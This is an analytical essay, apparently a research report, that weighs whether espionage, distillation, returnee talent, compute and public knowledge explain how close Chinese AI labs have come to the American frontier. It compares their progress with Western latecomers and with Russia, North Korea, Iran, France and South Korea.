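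Allen searched people's own web pages and profiles instead of using the catalogue. He looked for 31 leading contributors and former employees, and found where 22 of them had studied. Every core contributor to R1 whom he could trace had studied in China from first degree to graduate school. Two contributors to other DeepSeek papers had foreign doctorates, one from the University of Texas and one from Monash University in Australia. The Monash graduate had also been an intern at Nvidia. Allen's sample is small, but his method is more reliable than using the catalogue, and his results broadly support Liang's claim that the team behind V2 included nobody who had returned from overseas.

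Which American institutions DeepSeek's authors had been to matters more to the question of espionage than how many. Zegart and Johnston's list of 65 institutions includes Google, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and the one author with a Google affiliation was apparently still there. DeepSeek's authors therefore don't appear to have brought secrets home from frontier labs. The evidence is incomplete, because publication records can miss someone who worked for a secretive company and published nothing there.

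### What someone may take to a new job

A researcher who leaves an American lab for a Chinese one may legally use her general skill but not her old employer's secrets, even those she carries only in her memory. The two are often hard to tell apart. Suppose she advises her new team against an experiment. She may be using ordinary good judgement, or she may know that her old lab spent a month finding out that the idea fails, and knowledge of failures can also be a trade secret. After a few years in the field, she might not be sure which it is.

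American law leaves AI researchers fairly free to change jobs. Under the federal trade-secret statute, a court can restrict a researcher's new job only on evidence of threatened misuse of secrets, not merely because the researcher knows some. California, where most of the leading American labs are, voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Lawmakers accept that some secrets will leak so that people can change jobs, and the American AI industry has gained a lot from this mobility.

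In every version of this story, her career record shows only that she left one company and joined another. An outsider can infer from it that she had the opportunity to pass on secrets, and roughly how recent they would be, since someone who left in 2019 can't have taken a method that her old lab invented in 2024. But the outsider can't tell what she said in meetings. An insider who sends secrets to China without changing jobs also has an ordinary career record, as the prosecuted engineer Leon Ding did while he was at Google.

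### Home-grown skill or imported know-how

Most of DeepSeek's researchers must have learned to train large models in China, since they never worked anywhere else. If training such models takes a lot of tacit knowledge, people can evidently acquire it there. This is good evidence that a Chinese company can reach the frontier without people trained in American labs. But it doesn't show that DeepSeek stole nothing, since a skilled team could also use stolen material.

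"Home-trained" also needs some qualification. A student who interned at MSRA learned from the staff of an American company without leaving Beijing. Some of China's domestic know-how therefore came from foreign investment, although eight of the 13 supervisors and mentors Allen found had earned all their degrees in China.

Returnees may also matter a great deal, because they may have the tacit knowledge that stolen files lack. A few of them in the right positions could make stolen code useful. This is plausible for ByteDance and Tencent, which have hired senior people from American labs, but it fits DeepSeek poorly.

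However, a returnee can also make espionage less useful. If she already knows from public papers and her own experience which approach to try, learning the same thing from a stolen document doesn't help her team. Spies help most when they supply a specific, recent secret that no returnee knows, and a company full of experienced people needs such secrets less.

### If Chinese researchers leave the United States

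American labs depend heavily on Chinese-born researchers. According to KrASIA, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, up from 27% in 2019. A leaked list suggested that half of the first members of Meta's Superintelligence Lab came from China. An analysis by The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, a figure that leaves out Chinese-born staff who studied only in America. The Meta and GPT-5 figures both appear in a Chinese-language article by the news site ifeng (2026), which summarises a Washington Post piece by Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study of 2025 authors.

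Some of these researchers have reasons to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays, and several Chinese engineers told them that customs officers had seized and searched their devices or those of people they knew. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Going home has also become more attractive because researchers can now do frontier work there.

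In Carnegie's 2025 sample, about 1,800 Chinese-origin researchers worked outside China, and about 4,200 people worked in China. If a quarter of the 1,800 went home, China's total would grow by about 11%. If all of those returnees had been working in the United States, the US total of about 3,500 would fall by 13%.

The United States has made this mistake before. In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of being a communist. They held him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's first missiles. One case doesn't prove a rule, but it is hard to think of a Chinese spy in America who did as much for China's missile programme as Qian did after the United States drove him out.

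Keeping Chinese researchers also carries a risk, since some may come under pressure to spy. The argument for accepting that risk is that the United States would otherwise lose many researchers. Ma wants it to lift its 2020 restrictions on Chinese graduate students because American AI relies so much on them. Sheehan and Zhuang say that about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate have historically stayed. At that rate, if the United States turns away ten such students, it loses nine long-term researchers to stop one from going home with American training, and China may keep all ten.

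The restrictions would still slow the spread of know-how. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at Singapore's RSIS, who says elite researchers and founders may keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," he said. Losing that know-how would have hurt China badly in 1998, when its best computer scientists had few places at home to learn from world-class researchers, but it would hurt much less now that most of the people who built DeepSeek's models appear to have learned their trade in China.

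## What it means that many Chinese labs came close at once

Several Chinese companies now build models about as good as DeepSeek's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and wrote that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the front of the Chinese field. This is good evidence that the companies don't each have their own spies in an American lab, but it doesn't rule out espionage, because stolen knowledge could have reached many labs from a single source.

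### How far behind they are

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In late 2025 the best Chinese models were much closer to one another than to the American frontier:

| Model | Company | Released | Index score | Training compute (operations) |
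|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 145.3 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 145.1 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 144.6 | No estimate |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 146.8 | Unknown |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | 66 × 10²⁴ (speculative) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 154.0 | Unknown |

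The three Chinese companies' scores are within a point of one another. Their margins of error are two to four points, so some of this closeness is luck.

CAISI measures the lag by treating models as students and test tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and chooses the values that best fit the results:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

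CAISI estimates a Chinese model's lag by finding an earlier American model of similar ability and comparing their release dates. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was level with GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model, released in June 2026, with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

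The companies' own figures show a smaller gap. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was only about two months behind. It scored 97% on one mathematics test, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on an unpublished CAISI test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because developers can't tune a model to a test they haven't seen, and CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results.

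Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the five-point gap between Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, equals about four months. This conversion is rough. In May, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the frontier since January by an average of eight points and four months, but at 14 points a year, eight points would equal about seven months.

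Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, relays a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 15% early in the year to 3% in October. But Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index had already put it at 2.7%. Park (2026), writing in Korean in the Electronic Times, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model in late October on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

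Chinese models tend to be further behind at hacking. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, estimated in July that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued in a joint report with the House's China committee that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind. Its example was a Z.ai model that, in September, matched an American one from five months earlier, a gap only one month shorter.

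The lag has shrunk from probably around a year in 2023 to between four and eight months for most of 2026. The evidence is thinner for ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi, MiniMax and StepFun. Tencent and Xiaomi had models among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, but people also choose models because they are cheap.

### The argument from simultaneous success

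Suppose that a Chinese lab could get this close only by stealing something important from an American one, and that each lab's attempt had a 20% chance of success. The chance that five labs would all succeed separately is:

0.2⁵ = 0.03%

The five labs much more likely had something in common. But the calculation assumes the thefts were independent. If one spy service stole the material and gave it to all five labs, the chance is 20% again. It is also 20% if one lab stole a method and published it as its own, because the other four could then copy it without knowing where it came from.

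The argument therefore counts heavily against five separate thefts and hardly at all against one theft that many labs benefited from.

### What the Chinese labs have in common

These labs can all read the same papers, and they all saw OpenAI announce that reinforcement learning had worked. If public knowledge is the main reason they came close at once, capable labs in other countries should have caught up about as fast.

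The labs also draw on the same pool of people. Tsinghua faculty and graduates founded Baichuan, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to Recorded Future. People who studied together talk to one another and sometimes work for one another's companies. These ties spread ordinary know-how quickly, and they would do the same for a stolen technique.

Chinese labs also learn from one another's releases. Moonshot, for example, based the architecture of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek V3. Such copying would explain why the labs' scores are so close and why no company leads for long. DeepSeek had the best Chinese model in January 2025, Alibaba in July, Moonshot probably in November, DeepSeek again in April 2026 and Moonshot in July. These changes of leader count against one company having a lasting private source of American secrets, because we would expect that company to keep its lead. They are still consistent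 with a source that supplies all the labs.

Distillation from the same American models could also explain why many Chinese labs came close at once. Labs that train on the same models' outputs should acquire similar skills at similar times, and US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way. But the amount of copying doesn't seem to determine which lab is best. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's logs, about one for every 87 of MiniMax's, yet CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. This is only weak evidence, because the logs cover one American company and only the accounts it caught.

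Kimi K3's uneven abilities may be a better clue. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never gained full control of the target in 41 hacking tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder thought this supported the accusations of distillation. One possible reason is that American companies block many hacking requests, so a distiller can't collect good examples. But a lab that hadn't worked much on hacking would have the same weakness. A month later, Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

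The Chinese state is the remaining common factor, and the one that matters most for espionage. The House committees say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help sustain the leading developers. A government this closely involved could pass stolen material to them, but its financial and computing support is not evidence that it has.

Large-scale sharing of American secrets is less likely because Harris and Harris did not name DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai among the likely recipients, yet these are three of the four companies that most often appear near the frontier. Either the state chose different companies from the ones they named, or its help was not decisive.

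Sharing also makes exposure more likely. If 20 people at each of five labs knew that a method was stolen, and each had an independent 1% chance a year of revealing it, the chance of exposure within a year would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The risk is lower if the state disguises the source, so simultaneous success cannot rule out this kind of sharing.

### How quickly Western labs caught up

Western companies that were behind OpenAI provide a useful comparison. OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024, and these reasoning models followed:

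| Model | Company | Months after the o1 preview | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 4.3 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | xAI | 5.3 | 140.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 5.4 | 141.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 6.4 | 144.0 |

Google had also released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, and Moonshot released one called Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. DeepSeek was only about a month faster than xAI and Anthropic, and its model scored lower than theirs. There is no public evidence that the American labs that followed OpenAI stole its method. If a good lab normally takes four to six months to match an announced breakthrough, DeepSeek's speed needs no special explanation.

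A late start is not much of an obstacle either. xAI started in 2023, and its Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, slightly above o3. France's Mistral, which also started in 2023, released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. It scored 134.9, compared with 136.5 for the version of V3 that DeepSeek had released in March, and the margins of error overlap. As far as anyone knows, Mistral did this without help from spies.

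These companies are an imperfect control group. They could hire people from the leading American labs much more easily than DeepSeek could, and those people brought tacit knowledge. xAI also had a huge amount of compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ training operations, more than 100 times its estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking. The comparison shows that latecomers can catch up quickly without espionage, but not that they can do it with as few chips as Chinese labs have.

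Western followers have also overtaken OpenAI. Google did so on Epoch AI's index with Gemini 3 Pro, while no Chinese lab had taken the overall lead by the end of 2025. We would expect Chinese labs not to take the lead if they depended on American models or secrets, because a lab can't copy what does not yet exist. We would also expect this if they were short of chips.

### The compute gap

Chinese labs are severely short of compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The gap in individual training runs is similar. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute as training Kimi K2 Thinking.

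With fewer chips, a lab runs fewer experiments and trains smaller models, so it would trail even if it knew everything its rivals knew. Compute could also explain why the lag has stayed fairly steady. If both countries' compute grows at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, and the lag should too. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this is what happened. Without this explanation, a steady lag might suggest that Chinese labs were copying and always needed the same few months to do it.

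However, the compute gap seems too big for such a short lag. With compute needs halving every eight months, a tenfold shortage should put a lab about 27 months behind, not seven. Something has made up the other 20 months, which is equivalent to multiplying Chinese labs' compute by:

2^(20/8) ≈ 5.7

Distillation and DeepSeek's efficient designs could each account for a good part of this, and stolen secrets could also have contributed. But it would be a mistake to attribute the rest to espionage, because the calculation is unreliable for individual labs. Grok 3 took about 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek's V3 and scored only two points more than the March 2025 version. The same calculation would put xAI more than four years ahead. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's models were inefficient for their size.

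Chinese labs may also have more chips than outsiders think. Some smuggle them, and others rent them in foreign data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia. Nobody has published a reliable total. If the true compute gap were fourfold instead of tenfold, the expected lag would fall from 27 months to 16. The size of Kimi K3 suggests that Moonshot found a lot of compute. According to scaling01, the model has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4.

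Smuggling chips to China breaks American export law, but it isn't espionage because it transfers no secrets. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese labs can do on their own from what they get from the United States. They count smuggled chips in the American share, along with distillation, espionage, returnees, purchased reinforcement learning tasks and the everyday use of American models. The American share could therefore be very large even if it included hardly any espionage.

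If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs could keep improving through their own research, but they would soon run out of new answers from American models and new secrets to copy. Their present lag is therefore a poor guide to how much they would still improve.

### Start-ups and big technology companies

Some Chinese labs need distillation more than others, which makes it possible to test how much it matters. Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, wrote in his newsletter Interconnected that independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun rely on distillation most because they are short of good data. Labs inside Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can use data from their parent companies' other businesses.

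Xu also disputes the common belief that China has a data advantage. He found no Chinese equivalent of the American companies that pay engineers and consultants to write training examples. One team told him it had tried some Chinese suppliers and found their data too poor to be worth the time. He expects that losing access to American models would set some labs back until a domestic data industry developed.

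The American accusations mostly fit Xu's account. The agencies' September list includes all five of the independent labs he names but only one of the four big companies, Alibaba. If the agencies had picked six of the nine at random, the chance of including all five independents would be about 5%. But Alibaba doesn't fit. Xu noted that Anthropic had not caught any big company distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of a larger campaign than those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined, so having plenty of data evidently doesn't stop a company from wanting Claude's answers.

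Better evidence may come from how Chinese labs progress when their access to American models and chips is cut off. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported in mid-November that distillation was spreading among Chinese developers and could undercut American limits on chips. Within days, distillation became harder to do and chips became harder to get. OpenAI and Anthropic had been improving their safeguards, and on 19 November a new US rule required licences for much of the advanced computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

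Z.ai did not release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month as planned. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas compute. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the labs with stalled flagships.

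These reports are some of the most direct evidence that distillation speeds up a Chinese lab, but they come mainly from anonymous sources, and a company that has missed a deadline may want to blame Washington. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 the same week, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. For Moonshot, at least, the expected delay comes from losing chips. The effects of the two restrictions will also be hard to separate because they came so close together. If Xu is right about distillation, the new safeguards should hurt ByteDance and Tencent less than Z.ai and DeepSeek, though the chip rule could hurt all of them.

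## Why states with strong spy services but weak AI industries lag

Chinese labs have money, able researchers and a fair number of chips, so it is hard to tell how much any stolen secrets have contributed to their progress. Russia, North Korea and Iran also have capable spies or hackers, but their AI industries are weak. None of the three is near the frontier, which suggests that theft alone is not enough to reach it.

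### What their spies can do

Russia has the strongest record of espionage among these states. In 2020 its foreign intelligence service broke into several US government departments by tampering with updates to SolarWinds software. In 2024 Microsoft said the same hackers had read senior executives' email and accessed some of its source code. OpenAI was training its models on Microsoft's computers at the time, though nobody has reported that the hackers reached them.

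North Korea's hackers are best known for stealing money. DailyAI quotes Microsoft as calling the country a capable cyber threat focused on gathering intelligence and stealing cryptocurrency. According to the FBI, North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That is at least 24 times what DeepSeek probably spent on research compute for V3 and R1.

American prosecutors allege that Iran has stolen research on a large scale. In 2018 they charged nine Iranians with taking more than 31 terabytes of academic data from universities around the world, partly for the Revolutionary Guard.

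### Russia's best models

Sber, a state-controlled bank, makes GigaChat, the most independent of the main Russian models. Even so, its developers have said that DeepSeek V3 inspired it, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). The latest version has 432 billion weights and uses DeepSeek's compressed attention in some layers. Sber published these scores in *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, its description of the model:

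| Test | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| MATH-500 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| RuBQ (factual questions in Russian) | 76.1 | 81.0 | 78.3 |
| Average of 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

GigaChat has improved a lot, but Sber's comparison with DeepSeek is generous to it. Sber calls GigaChat 3.5 an "instant" model and compared it with DeepSeek's ordinary version, so the table leaves out the long reasoning that makes current models strong. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length, had already scored higher than GigaChat 3.5 on MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified in January 2025, though with a different test setup.

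Russian models placed lower in other rankings. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra placed 22nd on a Russian-language benchmark in March 2026, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026). In late 2025, the best Russian model placed 25th in a ranking by Russian-speaking users, according to *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima.

Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in September 2026 that Russia was about six months behind Chinese models, the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva reported. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber, gave the same figure in October and put the lag behind the best American models at about 12 months, according to Feshchuk (2026), writing in Russian for the state news outlet Vesti. The two figures are consistent, since Chinese models are four to eight months behind American ones. But the true lag is probably longer, because both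 men have an interest in promoting Sber's products.

Most other Russian companies start from Chinese weights. Tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, reported by bne IntelliNews, found that the main models from Yandex, T-Bank, MTS and Wildberries were all versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, had itself written that starting from Qwen's weights instead of random numbers cut the training time for its Alice AI model by an order of magnitude. Customers also choose Chinese models. On Yandex's own business platform, Yandex models handled only 54% of the text in the first half of 2026, while Qwen and DeepSeek handled about 35%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026).

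In November 2026 Yandex published a model that it had trained from scratch, described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). It has 80 billion weights and uses about 3 billion on each token. The design combines an attention method from Moonshot, DeepSeek's way of balancing experts, and Muon. On Yandex's test of facts that matter to Russians, it beat the base version of DeepSeek V4-Flash by 86.5% to 83.2%. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge in English, it lost by 79.0% to 89.4%. It is also a small model by current standards. Training on about 18 trillion tokens took roughly:

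6 × 3 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

DeepSeek used ten times as much for V3 in 2024, and OpenAI perhaps 200 times as much for GPT-5.

Yandex's account also suggests that its team worked without a stolen recipe, though the company would hardly mention one in public. The team looked for the best learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Only one of the public reports it reviewed gave an explicit formula, and after an adjustment, that formula gave less than half the rate that Yandex's own experiments indicated. A trial run at the rate from those experiments then became unstable, and the team tried several fixes before finding one that worked without slowing training or hurting results.

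### Chips, money and people

Gref blames the lag on a lack of computing power, arguing that the winners are those who can run many experiments at once. The Wall Street Journal found that Russia's imports of graphics chips and other AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level. That figure omits some shipments through third countries, but Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that the grey market has shrunk too, from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Sber hopes to buy Chinese chips instead, but Bryanski reported for Reuters in May 2026 that it would have to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

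Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, bne IntelliNews reports, while four American companies planned capital spending of at least $635 billion for 2026. Not all of the American money goes on AI, but on these figures the gap is at least 250-fold. With compute needs halving every eight months, closing it through methods alone would take:

8 × log₂ 250 ≈ 64 months of progress

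Even Aschenbrenner's highest estimate of what American secrets are worth, a hundredfold gain in compute, would not be enough.

Many of the people who could use stolen secrets have left Russia. Russian officials say at least 100,000 IT specialists emigrated in 2022 and have not returned. Anna Fedosova, a former Russian tech worker who now runs a start-up in Prague, told the Wall Street Journal that 70% to 80% of the most talented AI workers had gone, though this is one person's guess. Russia also spent 0.94% of its GDP on research and development in 2023, compared with 2.6% in China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*.

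In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) argues that Russia lags because entrepreneurs won't build great companies where courts can't protect their property. This probably matters, although China has produced several strong AI companies without independent courts.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea has no known model comparable to GigaChat. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (Kim, 2024) reports that the country has worked on AI since at least 1998, when it developed a program called Eunbyul. *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) reports that state media showed scholars learning about ChatGPT in February 2025, soon after OpenAI banned North Korean accounts.

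North Korea's hackers can steal $1.5 billion, but basic obstacles make it hard to turn that money into a data centre. A defector quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* named foreign contacts, internet access and high-performance hardware as obstacles. According to The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025), only three semiconductor plants operate in the country, and Russia can't supply advanced chips because it imports its own.

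North Korea's government may not want a frontier model. In May 2026 it announced a test of a cruise missile with AI guidance, according to The Independent's *North Korea ‘admits using artificial intelligence’ in new missile test* (2026). Such a system has to be small and reliable, and it doesn't need a frontier model's ability to write.

Iran had a technology boom in the 2010s, when sanctions kept out foreign competitors and local versions of Amazon and Uber grew. Kiselev says that members of the elite then seized these businesses and many entrepreneurs gave up. No known Iranian model is close to the frontier, and Iranian developers have built on foreign weights. Dorna, a Persian model that the company Part AI released in 2024, is a version of Meta's smallest Llama 3 model.

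### Sufficient or merely helpful

The claim that espionage can bring a state to the frontier whatever else it lacks is stronger than the claim that it helps a state with chips and engineers get there sooner. The three laggards are evidence against the stronger claim only if they have tried to steal AI secrets, and there is little sign that they have. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, warns that Russia's "highly capable intelligence services could also steal secrets", but gives no example.

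Russia's plans suggest that frontier AI is not a top priority. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a strategy of adapting open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use, without competing at the frontier. Russia does get American technology for its top priorities, such as drones. American companies made 57% of the processors among the AI-related parts recovered from Russian drones.

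Open-weight models also make theft less attractive. The best ones trail the frontier by only about four months, so stealing the newest American model would give Russia little beyond what Yandex can already download. Algorithmic secrets might be more useful, but Russia has few chips to use them on.

The lag of states with strong spy services but weak AI industries is strong evidence that a good spy service can't replace an AI industry, but it is little evidence about whether spying helps China. Suppose that stolen methods halve the compute anyone needs for a given result, and that this saves eight months. A Russian lab that would have been 20 months behind is then 12 months behind, and a Chinese lab that would have been 15 months behind is seven months behind. Theft has helped both equally, but Russia's remaining lag could be mistaken for evidence that theft doesn't work.

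### France and South Korea

France and South Korea are still behind, although they have able researchers and can buy American chips legally. Neither has a comparable record of alleged AI theft, though American officials accused France of spying on American companies in the 1980s and 1990s. France's Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 12 points below OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index, a gap of roughly ten months at the recent rate of progress. As of June 2026, American and Chinese companies had made all 13 of the highest-scoring models in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026).

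Talent is not the main problem, at least in South Korea. KAIST was among the top three institutions at NeurIPS in 2025, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. But a frontier lab needs billions of dollars a year. The largest funding round of France's Mistral by the end of 2025 was €1.7 billion, while OpenAI had raised more than $6 billion in 2024 alone. Even rich countries with legal access to chips use Chinese AI technology. In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped the internet company Naver from a competition to build a national model, partly because Naver had used a component of Qwen, a Chinese model.

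A country can therefore lag by a year because it lacks scale and money, so Russia's lag needs no special explanation. Open knowledge alone does not easily explain China's progress, because French and South Korean engineers can read the same papers and download the same weights, yet Chinese labs have got closer to the frontier. China has far more researchers and more competing companies, which may account for the whole difference. Distillation or espionage may also have contributed, but five countries are too few to separate these causes.

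### What a better comparison would need

A fairer test would compare countries or labs that had similar chips, money and staff, but only some of which had received stolen secrets. Researchers would have to know who had tried to steal what, and when the material reached engineers. The best evidence might come from comparing labs within a single country. If a Chinese lab received American secrets for a year and then its source was arrested, researchers could check whether it slowed down relative to other Chinese labs. Russia's case would be more informative if the country got plenty of Chinese chips, because its lag would then depend more on what its engineers know. Outsiders would also have to test Russian models, since most of the detailed scores come from Sber and Yandex.

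### Running a stolen model

Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips and much less skill than using American work to build a new one, so a state with a weak AI industry could still benefit from theft. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so if the model's weights fill four terabytes, four servers could hold them. Russia's grey-market imports have fallen to dozens of servers a year, but even these could hold several copies. Each copy could serve many users at once, enough for a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory, though not for a national chatbot.

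The order of the countries would then change. Until the stolen model went out of date, a state a year behind would gain more from it than China would, and North Korea might gain the most. The advantage over a free model would still be small unless the thief took something the American company had not released.

There is no public evidence that any state has run a stolen model, but rankings of published models could not reveal it. If Russian intelligence were running one, for example, GigaChat's scores would stay the same.
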